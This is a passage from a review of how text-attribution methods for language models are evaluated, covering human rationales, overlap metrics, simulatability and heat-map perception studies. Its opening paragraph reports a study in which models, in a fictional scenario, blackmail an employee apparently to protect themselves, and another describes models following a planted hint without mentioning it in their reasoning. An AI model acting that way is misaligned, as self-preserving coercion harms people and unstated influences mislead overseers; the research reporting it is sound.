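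Holding the reasoning fixed also causes the same problem as the two words of praise if the model states a result twice. Resampling has a related problem, because the model can write the removed idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by considering only continuations in which the idea never returned. They studied four models in a fictional scenario in which the model blackmails an employee, apparently to protect itself. With ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. With the restricted set of continuations, sentences in which the model planned the blackmail stood out as important, while statements such as "My survival takes precedence" had almost no effect on the decision.

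Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps do not change the answer's probability. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with little loss of performance. This provides a simple test for attribution methods, which should give the later steps scores near zero when the target is the final answer.

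Macar and colleagues also planted a cause, by giving a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked one response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

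The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the prompt no longer contained the hint. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. Across all the responses, the word "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, was 30 per cent less common when the model had seen a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that an unmentioned hint can work by making the other answers less likely, as well as by supporting the hinted one.

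A heat map that highlights the few most important sentences would probably miss an influence like this, even if every score were accurate. Copying longer and longer parts of the reasoning revealed the influence because it measures the sentences' combined effect. The method also required the researchers to know about the hint, since they had to compare prompts with and without it.

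## Do attributions agree with the words people mark as evidence?

Someone has to retrain a model or write its prompt to plant a cause. An easier check for ordinary text is to ask people which words justify the correct answer and see whether an attribution highlights the same ones. Researchers call the marked words or sentences a human rationale. However, an attribution is supposed to show what the model used, which may differ from the evidence people mark for the answer.

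### How people mark evidence

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets into one benchmark, each with human rationales, the parts of the text that people marked as evidence. The texts range from pairs of short sentences to medical trial reports of almost 5,000 tokens, in which doctors marked some of the evidence. People marked phrases in the film reviews but whole sentences in most of the other datasets.

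The words people mark as evidence depend on the instructions they are given. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither, in which case the pair is neutral. Annotators had to mark words in both sentences for contradictions, but could mark words only in the second sentence for neutral pairs. A model has to compare the two sentences to recognise a neutral pair, so a faithful attribution would probably also highlight words in the first sentence, which the annotators were not allowed to mark.

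Annotators may also stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer. In the review with two words of praise, someone might mark only "brilliant", and a method that highlighted "superb" would then seem wrong. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence in some of the test texts.

People given the same instructions do not always mark the same words as evidence. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for checking claims against sources. The lower figure is probably too high, because it measures each annotator's agreement with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own marks.

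Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, asked three crowd workers to label each of about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. For posts that most of them called hateful or offensive, two or three workers marked the words that justified the label, on average 5.5 words or other tokens per post. Agreement on the labels was 0.46 by Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three workers chose different labels for 919 posts. The workers who marked the words had not always labelled the post, so some may have had to justify a label they disagreed with.

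Annotators probably marked some words as evidence for wrong labels. The classifier in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and found problems with 335 of the labels. They did not review posts where the classifier agreed with the label, so these figures do not give an error rate for the whole dataset.

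### How to score the overlap

Let $H$ be the set of words a person marked and $M$ the method's $k$ highest-scoring words. The usual measure is token F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$P = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}, \qquad R = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a person marks three words, and a method ranks them first, third and fourth. F1 is 0.50 if $k$ is 1, 0.67 if it is 3, 0.86 if it is 4 and 0.75 if it is 5, although the ranking is the same. Average precision does not require choosing $k$. It is the mean of the precision at the rank of each marked word, here (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.81. ERASER uses the area under the precision–recall curve, which is nearly the same thing.

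Mathew and colleagues set $k$ to 5 for every post because that was the average number of marked tokens. But the number of words people mark can vary widely between texts. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) report in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* that people marked four words on average in e-SNLI, with a standard deviation of three. They suggest choosing $k$ separately for each text by counting the tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above the average positive score.

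F1 also penalises near misses. Kamp and colleagues looked at two-word phrases such as "the ships" in a model based on DistilBERT. The plain gradient nearly always picked the noun, but in almost half of those cases input times gradient picked the article. If a person had marked only "ships", input times gradient would get no credit for finding the right phrase. It may also be unreliable here, because DistilBERT normalises its embeddings as BERT does. Kamp and colleagues also note that two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about which methods match people best.

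### High agreement with low faithfulness

DeYoung and colleagues measured how well attributions agree with the words people marked. They also measured comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's output falls when the top-scoring words are removed. The table gives agreement first and comprehensiveness second for five of their datasets. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Film reviews | Checking claims | Questions on several sentences | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs |
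|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.11 |
| Gradient | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.51 / 0.44 |
| Random | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.03 | 0.19 / 0.03 | 0.59 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.08 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on all five datasets, but attention agreed best with people on three of them. On the commonsense questions, LIME's scores agreed with people less than random scores did, yet removing its top words had three times the effect of removing random ones. These figures show that the two kinds of test can rank methods in opposite orders, but they don't prove that LIME was the most faithful method, because removal tests favour it.

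On the other two datasets, attention scored 0.51 and 0.53 for agreement, while every other method scored 0.07 or less. Attention's high scores may be an artefact of how the area was calculated. If a method gives every token the same score, a common calculation returns (1 + $q$)/2, where $q$ is the share of tokens that people marked. Judging by the results for random scores, $q$ was about 0.014 and 0.074, which would give 0.51 and 0.54. Attention could therefore have scored this high by spreading its weights almost evenly over very long texts, without identifying any evidence.

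Mathew and colleagues trained classifiers to direct their attention to the words that people had marked. In a recurrent network, this raised the attention weights' token F1 from 0.37 to 0.51, but comprehensiveness stayed at 0.28 and sufficiency got slightly worse. The weights matched people's marks more closely, but there was no sign that the network relied more on the highlighted words. Although token F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.41 in BERT, the training helped it separate toxic from normal posts about the same community. Its score on this task rose from 0.76 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

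### Grammar as the expected evidence

Grammar can also determine which words should count as evidence. A verb agrees with its subject, so if a language model continues "the consultant that loves the parents" with a singular verb, "consultant" should matter more than "parents". Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested gradient methods on sentences like this, and on texts where a pronoun had to match a person's gender. If the model chose the wrong form, they reversed the expected ranking, so "parents" had to score higher. Ordinary human rationales are not adjusted this way, so they explain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one.

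A model's choice of verb also depends on meaning, so Ding and Koehn replaced the last layer with one that predicts only number (singular or plural) or gender (masculine or feminine). The table shows how often each method passed the test on a 16-layer transformer. Random scores would pass about half the time.

| Method | Number, news text | Number, constructed sentences | Gender, long documents | Gender, constructed sentences |
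|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 55% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| SmoothGrad | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Integrated gradients | 73% | 85% | 83% | 81% |

SmoothGrad did best on this model, but on one of the two recurrent designs, integrated gradients beat it on three of the four datasets. On the other recurrent design, input times gradient passed only 29 to 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

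These results are better evidence about faithfulness than agreement with ordinary rationales is, because the expected answer depends on what the model did. Still, nobody checked that the models relied on the nouns. In the example, "loves" also reveals that the subject is singular, so a model could get the verb right from "loves" alone. When a model chooses a plural verb by mistake, the cause may be a general bias toward plurals rather than the word "parents".

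### Asking the model to mark its own evidence

Chat models can also list the words that support an answer. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues compared such lists with attribution scores in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024). They used e-SNLI and 100 short biographies from which the model had to identify a medical occupation. In the comparison below, each method was meant to select as many words as people had marked in that text. The number before each slash is the token F1 of the best attribution method (attention, the plain gradient or input times gradient), and the number after it is the token F1 of the better of two prompts.

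| Model | Sentence pairs | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46 / 47 | 41 / 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49 / 51 | 41 / 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45 / 45 | 39 / 59 |

Random words scored 27 on the sentence pairs and 22 on the biographies. The prompted lists matched the words people marked clearly better on the biographies, but hardly better on the sentence pairs. The number of words selected mattered more. Selecting a fixed 20 per cent of the words, rather than as many as people had marked, lowered the plain gradient's F1 from 46 to 37 for Mistral on the sentence pairs.

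In this comparison, Fayyaz and colleagues gave the models the correct label and asked for words that supported it. A model can name such words without having based its own decision on them. The open models' accuracy on the sentence pairs was close to chance. When every word of both sentences was masked, Llama 2's label changed in only 0.3 per cent of cases, so its decisions barely depended on the text. Yet the words it listed when prompted and those picked out by its attention weights both matched people's choices far better than random words did. Masking might have changed the probabilities without changing the label, but the result is still a clear reason not to treat agreement with people as evidence that a model relied on those words.

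The researchers then fine-tuned the models on each task, which made all three open models much more accurate on the sentence pairs. For Llama 2, the F1 of input times gradient rose from 37 to 46, while the better prompt's score stayed at 51. One would expect this if attribution scores depend on how the model uses the text and the prompted lists mostly reflect general knowledge of the task.

Fayyaz and colleagues also masked the words each method selected in the fine-tuned models and counted how often the label changed. For Llama 3 on the sentence pairs, the label changed in 55 per cent of cases with the plain gradient, 56 per cent with input times gradient, and 47 and 51 per cent with the two prompts. The best attribution method beat the better prompt in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The words a model lists when prompted can therefore match people's choices better while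 including fewer of the words that affect its decision.

More surprisingly, the words that people had marked did even better. Masking them changed Llama 3's label on 62 per cent of the sentence pairs. They beat both prompts in all six settings and the best attribution method in four. This supports the idea that a model trained on a task comes to rely on much the same evidence as people do, but it isn't conclusive because the masked texts are out-of-distribution.

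### Whole sentences and groups of sentences

HotpotQA comes with marks on the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues used it to test SPEX, which scores groups of sentences. If $S_i$ is the group with the $i$-th strongest interaction and $H$ the set of marked sentences, their measure is

$$\text{Recovery@}r = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{|H \cap S_i|}{|S_i|}.$$

With $r = 10$, SPEX scored higher than two other methods that score groups of up to three sentences, whatever the number of masks. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest group of three was exactly the three marked sentences. Sentences are easier to compare than words, because often only one or two sentences contain the specific fact an answer depends on. However, the measure is not a percentage of success. If a text has only two marked sentences, they can form only three groups, so no method can score 1 over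 ten groups. The model may also know some of the answers from training, and a faithful attribution could then give the marked sentences little weight.

### Hate speech and slurs

*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) tests an attribution method on three language models fine-tuned as classifiers on HateXplain. The method looks for patterns in how a model's internal vectors change from one token to the next. The paper compares it with integrated gradients on recall, which is the share of the expected words that appear in a method's top ten, and on accuracy drop, which is how much worse the classifier does on hateful posts when the top words are masked.

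| Model | Integrated gradients: recall / accuracy drop | DMDINTEL: recall / accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 / 51% | 0.64 / 46% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 / 57% | 0.64 / 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 / 35% | 0.65 / 45% |

Joshi and colleagues explain the results for integrated gradients by saying that it concentrates on a narrow set of toxic keywords and overlooks words that matter in context. For Llama and Qwen, if masking a few slurs does more damage than masking a broader selection of words, the classifiers themselves may depend on the slurs. Integrated gradients would then be the more faithful method, and its lower recall would reflect a fault in the classifiers, which might miss hateful posts without slurs and flag harmless posts that quote them.

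The evidence for either reading is limited. The paper doesn't report how many of the top words were slurs, and in one of its examples integrated gradients also selected "know", "mean" and "bag". The expected words came from GPT-4.1 rather than HateXplain's annotators. GPT-4.1's rankings had a similarity score of 0.54 with human rankings of 100 hateful posts, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.62 between two human annotators.

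### Legal experts and court cases

People can also judge a finished explanation. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a version of BERT to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The model's F1 score was 0.77. They extracted passages from each case with MaRC, which learns a mask that keeps the passages needed for the prediction, and ISR, which chooses among several attribution methods separately for each case.

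Four legal experts developed guidelines on twelve pilot cases. In a later training round, they judged whether single passages supported a violation, and their agreement had an α of 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. In the main study, one expert read only the extracted passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish it. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. Passages that a second expert had marked by hand were sufficient far more often, although they contained fewer words in total than MaRC's.

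Many of the extracted passages were unreadable, such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, despite strong faithfulness scores. But not all the scores were strong. Masking ISR's passages lowered the classifier's F1 to 0.52, and masking passages chosen by random scores lowered it to 0.54, so ISR may have failed to find what the model used. Masking MaRC's passages lowered F1 further, to 0.44, and masking LIME's lowered it to 0.41.

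The format also makes the test harsh, because a short fragment can contain the words that influenced the classifier and still make no sense to a lawyer. The study is good evidence that these extracts could not justify a decision in court, at least for the ten cases, but much weaker evidence about whether the classifier relied on legally relevant facts.

### What a match or a mismatch shows

Researchers disagree about how much any of these comparisons can show. Some argue that a competent model should use the same evidence as people, because that evidence usually determines the right answer. On this view, if an attribution highlights something else, either the method or the model should be examined more closely. Fayyaz and colleagues' fine-tuning results give this view some support, and Mathew and colleagues hoped that training on human rationales would make models decide more as people do.

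Critics reply that a human rationale describes the task rather than the model an attribution describes. DeYoung and colleagues themselves say that agreement does not establish what a model relied on. A benchmark that rewards agreement would penalize an attribution for correctly showing that a classifier relied on film titles.

What follows from a match or a mismatch depends on whether the model is sound, meaning that it relies on evidence people would accept.

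If a model decides for sound reasons and its attribution matches the words people marked, the attribution is probably right for that text. But the match is only weak evidence that the method works, because a method that highlighted emotional words in every review would match just as well without examining the model.

If a sound model's attribution doesn't match the words people marked, the method may have failed. One first has to rule out that the model used other good evidence, such as the second of two words of praise when people marked only the first, or that the method picked an article instead of its noun. Scores on internal vectors can also fall on punctuation without the method being wrong.

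If a model is unsound but its attribution matches the words people marked, the attribution is misleading, as with the high score for "wonderful" in the review of "The Lantern Room". This is the most dangerous combination, because the explanation looks convincing and so nobody has a reason to investigate.

If an unsound model's attribution doesn't match the words people marked as evidence, the attribution may have revealed the model's fault. But random scores would also disagree with people, so the user has to check that the highlighted words affect the output, for example by swapping the title for a different one.

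Users see only whether there is a match, and have to guess whether the model is sound. Suppose a model uses sound evidence for 80 of 100 texts and a shortcut for the other 20. One method is mostly faithful, and the other always picks words that are typical of the task. These made-up counts show how they might compare:

| Evidence and result | Mostly faithful method | Method that picks typical words |
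|---|---|---|
| Sound, match | 72 | 72 |
| Sound, mismatch | 8 | 8 |
| Shortcut, match | 2 | 18 |
| Shortcut, mismatch | 18 | 2 |

The first method is much more useful for finding the shortcut, but a benchmark based on agreement would rank the second higher, because it agrees with people on 90 texts and the first on only 74. Of the first method's 26 mismatches, 18 (69 per cent) are texts where the model used the shortcut. For the second method, the figure is 2 out of 10, the same share as among all the texts, so its mismatches don't help find the shortcut.

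A mismatch is therefore a useful warning only if we already have evidence that the method is faithful to this kind of model. Agreement is useful for testing the method itself when we know that the model relies on the marked words. The test with a password hidden in a long prompt comes close to meeting this condition. Ordinary reviews don't, because a model can often reach the right label in several ways.

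### A test with marks and verified reliance

A better experiment would combine human marks with a check on each model. Researchers could take film reviews in which several people had marked every word they saw as evidence, and add an actor's name to each review. They would train one classifier on data where the names were random and another on data where the names determined the label.

The researchers would then check what each classifier relied on. Rewriting the marked phrases should change the first classifier's label, but rewriting the rest of the review should not. Changing the name should change the second classifier's label, whatever the review's opinion of the film. The researchers would keep only the texts that passed these checks and run every attribution method on them for both classifiers.

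A faithful method would highlight the marked phrases for the first classifier and the name for the second, while a method that picks plausible words would highlight the same phrases for both. The difference between a method's agreement scores on the two classifiers would measure how well it responds to the model, which requires both scores. The test should also include classifiers that rely on both kinds of evidence, since real models often do.

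Researchers could test the main claim of those who value agreement by applying the same edits to accurate models trained on ordinary data, with no planted names, and counting how often the marked words determined the output. If the marked words did so for nearly all texts in a task, disagreement with people would be good evidence against an attribution method on that task. A low agreement score would be little evidence against the method if accurate models often used something else.

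## Do attributions help people predict a model?

Even a faithful attribution is of little use if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. People may misjudge how high the scores are, or read them correctly and still not know what the model will do with another text. Researchers have tested for these problems using several measures. Perceived importance is how much a reader thinks a word mattered to the model, and perceived faithfulness is how well the reader thinks the explanation describes the model. Trust is the reader's willingness to rely on the model's outputs. Predictive success is how often the reader correctly predicts the model's output, and it is the only one of these measures that researchers can check by running the model.

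### Reading the colours

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers heat maps of 150 short review sentences, supposedly from a sentiment classifier. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The colours were random and differed between participants, so a word's properties could not influence the ratings through its colour.

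Colour had the largest effect. It shifted perceived importance by roughly ten units on the continuous scale fitted to the 7,500 ratings, while each of the other factors shifted it by about one at most. Participants also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and their ratings rose as the session went on.

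Some participants may have read the colours correctly but doubted them. The question was about a word's importance to the model, so someone with those doubts could reasonably judge by the word's meaning instead. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

The effect of word length is harder to defend. A longer word has a larger coloured area, and the effect disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with a bar above each word. It should have remained if participants had believed that long words matter more.

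They repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 new participants, English reviews and real integrated gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Sentence length, the order of presentation and a colour's rank within its sentence each affected them in two. Emotional meaning affected them only in the first study, though the German study did not test it.

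In the third study, Schuff and colleagues also tested two corrections, the bars and adjusted colours, showing each participant 50 sentences in each format. The adjusted colours were paler for words that people were likely to overrate and stronger for words they were likely to underrate. They stopped the ratings from drifting over the session, but introduced a distortion from word length. Neither format removed most of the other effects, including the tendency to judge a colour against the others in the sentence.

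How important a word seems to readers also depends on the colours of neighbouring words. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) collected ratings for 150 Wikipedia sentences. Of the raters, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores for a fact-checking model. With random scores, a strong colour on "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strong colour on a neighbour outside the phrase made the rated word seem less important. The shifts were at most about one unit on the fitted scale.

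With SHAP scores, however, the neighbouring word on the right had both kinds of effect within a phrase. The study is therefore good evidence that neighbouring words influence readers, but it gives no simple rule for correcting the colours. Jacovi and colleagues question whether heat maps should score single words at all.

### What a prediction test has to control

Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a text. In counterfactual simulation, they see the output for one text and predict it for an altered one. What matters is the improvement over people's predictions without the explanation:

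$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without explanations}.$$

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used in 2020. Participants predict the model's outputs first without explanations and then with them.

The comparison is needed because people can often predict a model just by doing its task. If a sentiment classifier labels 95 per cent of reviews correctly, someone who ignores the heat maps and labels every review correctly will predict the classifier's label 95 per cent of the time. Researchers can make this strategy useless by choosing texts so that the model gets half of them wrong.

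An explanation can also leak the model's output. A written explanation may state it, and a heat map can reveal it through the words it highlights. Suppose a review says that the plot is awful and the acting is wonderful. A program that knows the classifier's label could highlight "wonderful" when the label is positive and "awful" when it is negative. Readers would then predict the label correctly in both cases, even if the classifier had relied only on the film's title.

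This problem affects the automated test that Sun uses to approximate usefulness to people. A second model learns to predict the first model's outputs, with the highest-scoring parts of each text added to its input, and it receives these parts during testing too. Sun argues that these explanations add no information, but the choice of which words to highlight can reveal the label even though the words are already in the text. A safer design shows people explanations only while they are learning about the model, then tests them on new texts without explanations. This is also closer to real use, because people usually want to predict outputs that the model has not yet produced.

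### A human test of contrastive explanations

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict a model's choices better than ordinary ones do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and chose the one they thought GPT-2 preferred. The 20 word pairs were easy to confuse, such as "son" and "brother". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, and for each pair saw either one kind of explanation or none. GPT-2 was right on half the sentences. The table shows how often the students predicted its choice correctly.

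| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Input times gradient | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive input times gradient | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive leave-one-out | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

There is only weak evidence for Yin and Neubig's conclusion that all four kinds of explanation seem to help and that contrastive ones help more. The largest gain over no explanation is 4.2 percentage points, or 34 more correct answers out of 800. The margin of error for that difference would be about 4.7 points if all the answers were independent, and it is probably larger because each condition included only 20 blocks of 40 sentences. They estimate the effect of contrast on accuracy at 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050.

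When GPT-2 was wrong, the students predicted its choice at about chance level whatever they were shown, and this is the case that matters most to someone looking for faults. They also saw the explanations while making their predictions, so the results don't show that they learned anything they could apply to a new sentence. A contrastive map can hint at the word GPT-2 preferred because it is computed for that word, although Yin and Neubig argue that a heat map cannot easily reveal the answer.

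Contrast raised the share of leave-one-out explanations that the students found useful by 18 points, but raised their accuracy by only 1.5 points. Their opinions had some basis, since with contrastive leave-one-out they were right 71 per cent of the time when they found the explanation useful and 54 per cent when they did not. Some of that difference may come from the sentences, because the students made most of their mistakes on sentences where no word favoured either option.

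### When a language model makes the predictions

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so recent studies often use a language model as the predictor. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini to compare attributions with models' own explanations. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received one question and a model's answer, then predicted the same model's answer to another question about the same passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

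The attributions came from MExGen, which scores sentences and words by removing them. Hong and Roth put the top-scoring sentence after a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also tried the top word alone, the sentence and word together, and a more fluent version written by another language model. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

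| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A single influential sentence helped far more than a single word, and fluent writing did not make an attribution more useful. The models' step-by-step reasoning helped most. But the prompts printed in the paper's appendix do not include the passage, so a quoted sentence also gives GPT-5-mini part of the text it needs to answer the second question. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and the top-scoring sentence raised it by 16.9. The top-scoring sentence may have helped more because a sentence that answers one question is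 more likely than a random one to answer another. Comparing it with a sentence chosen because it contains the answer, without using the model's scores, would test whether the scores add anything beyond locating the answer.

The same doubt applies to the step-by-step reasoning. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini a different model's reasoning, its predictions improved 79 to 98 per cent as much as they did with the target model's own reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or the task. In one example, the reasoning already included the fact that the passage did not mention the office in the second question, which gave away the model's answer, "NA".

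The advantage of a sentence alone over a sentence and word together is also unreliable. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, each raised accuracy for Llama by 3.9 points. Adding a word to a quoted sentence removes no information, so the large difference with GPT-5-mini probably comes more from that predictor than from the attributions.

Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each target model's answers, with or without explanations in the training data, and then tested it without explanations. The gain from attributions disappeared. Training with the top sentence as the explanation changed the score by −1.0 points for Llama, 0 for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen. Training on Llama's step-by-step reasoning still raised the score by 15.3 points.

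A language model used as the predictor may also ignore the explanation and do the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with classifiers, using texts that the classifier got wrong half the time, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. The predictor saw examples of the classifier's outputs, in some cases with word scores from LIME, and then predicted its labels for new texts without explanations. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have shared at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its outputs.

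Adding LIME scores improved Qwen3.5 9B's predictions by a statistically significant amount, but the gain was small compared with the variation between settings. Two other predictors gave similar results, while Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern. On film reviews, predictors gave the correct label almost every time whatever the prompt contained, so the explanations could do little to improve their predictions. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

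Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents the predictor from simply doing the task itself, but an explanation can then score well by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues created a useless explanation that revealed only this, and it beat every genuine concept-based explanation. They recommend including a baseline like this, testing more of the classifier's mistakes and using several predictors.

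If a language model predicts better when given an explanation, the explanation contains information that at least one reader can use. This doesn't show that people would use it, or that the information is about the model being explained. A lack of improvement is equally hard to interpret, because an explanation that doesn't help a language model might still help a person. The language model also receives the attribution as text, so this test cannot detect how colours and word lengths distort people's reading of it.

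Hong and Roth acknowledge that nobody knows how closely such results match human understanding. Researchers could find out by giving people and language models the same prediction task. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors, but it tests models' explanations of themselves rather than attributions.

### What practitioners prefer

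Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on people by measuring perceived faithfulness and preference. They asked 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company to compare pairs of heat maps that explained a model's summaries of news articles. Participants chose the map that seemed to explain better how the model had produced the summary, and said which map they preferred.

In one comparison, participants judged scores based on the summary's log-probability against scores based only on how similar the model's new summaries were to the original. The text-only version seemed more faithful to 57 per cent of participants and the log-probability version to 35 per cent, while 64 per cent preferred the text-only version and 31 per cent the other. This is encouraging for people who use models that return only text, but it doesn't show that the text-only scores were more faithful.

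Participants also rated C-LIME, the paper's variant of LIME, as more faithful than its local version of Shapley values. On a removal test with the same model and dataset, the two scored almost the same, at 13.6 and 13.8, where higher is better. An older method, PartitionSHAP, scored 9.4, yet participants' ratings of it and C-LIME did not differ significantly. The paper says that the human ratings agree with its automated tests, but these results suggest that people's ratings depend on something other than what the removal test measures, perhaps how tidy or familiar the highlighted phrases look. Removal tests have their own faults, so neither the ratings nor the test scores settle which method is most faithful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the study measures perception rather than faithfulness.

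Asking people which heat map they prefer doesn't measure trust, since they can prefer one without relying on the model any more than before. Adebayo and colleagues came closer to measuring trust by asking people whether they would recommend a classifier. A direct test would record how often people accept a model's correct outputs and how often they accept its incorrect ones. A heat map that made people accept both more often would increase trust without improving their decisions.

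### Debugging a prompt

An engineer can also use a heat map as a hint about what to change in a prompt, without trying to predict the model. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google tool for this. The user selects part of a model's response, and the tool colours the preceding text by gradient norm or input times gradient. It can add up the scores over words, sentences or paragraphs. The user then edits the prompt and runs the model again.

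In one illustrative case, a developer writes a prompt for recommending restaurant dishes, and the model tells someone who can't eat eggs that a quiche is "worth trying". The heat map's strongest colour is on a line from an example in the prompt, about a soup that contains onions and a customer who dislikes them. The mistake is in the next line, which recommends the soup anyway. The developer notices it because it is so close to the highlighted line, corrects it and runs the prompt again.

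In another case, the model gets a calculation wrong, and the developer removes some annotations from the prompt. The heat map then concentrates on the relevant numbers, but the answer is still wrong. Developers therefore still need to check the output, even when the map looks more sensible.

Tenney and colleagues concede that most of these methods do not causally predict a model's behaviour, and that long segments may look more important than their scores imply. With the gradient norm, long segments also tend to get higher scores, because a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' norms, which are never negative. Tenney and colleagues report that this did not seem to be a major problem in the cases they tried.

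The case studies did not measure trust or predictive success, and they do not show that the heat map saved any time. A developer who reread the restaurant prompt might have found the mistake just as quickly. A fair test would give developers the same faulty prompts with a real heat map, a random one or none, and record how many faults they fixed and how long it took. Comparing the real and random maps would show whether the scores help, or whether any colouring that makes people reread the prompt would work as well.
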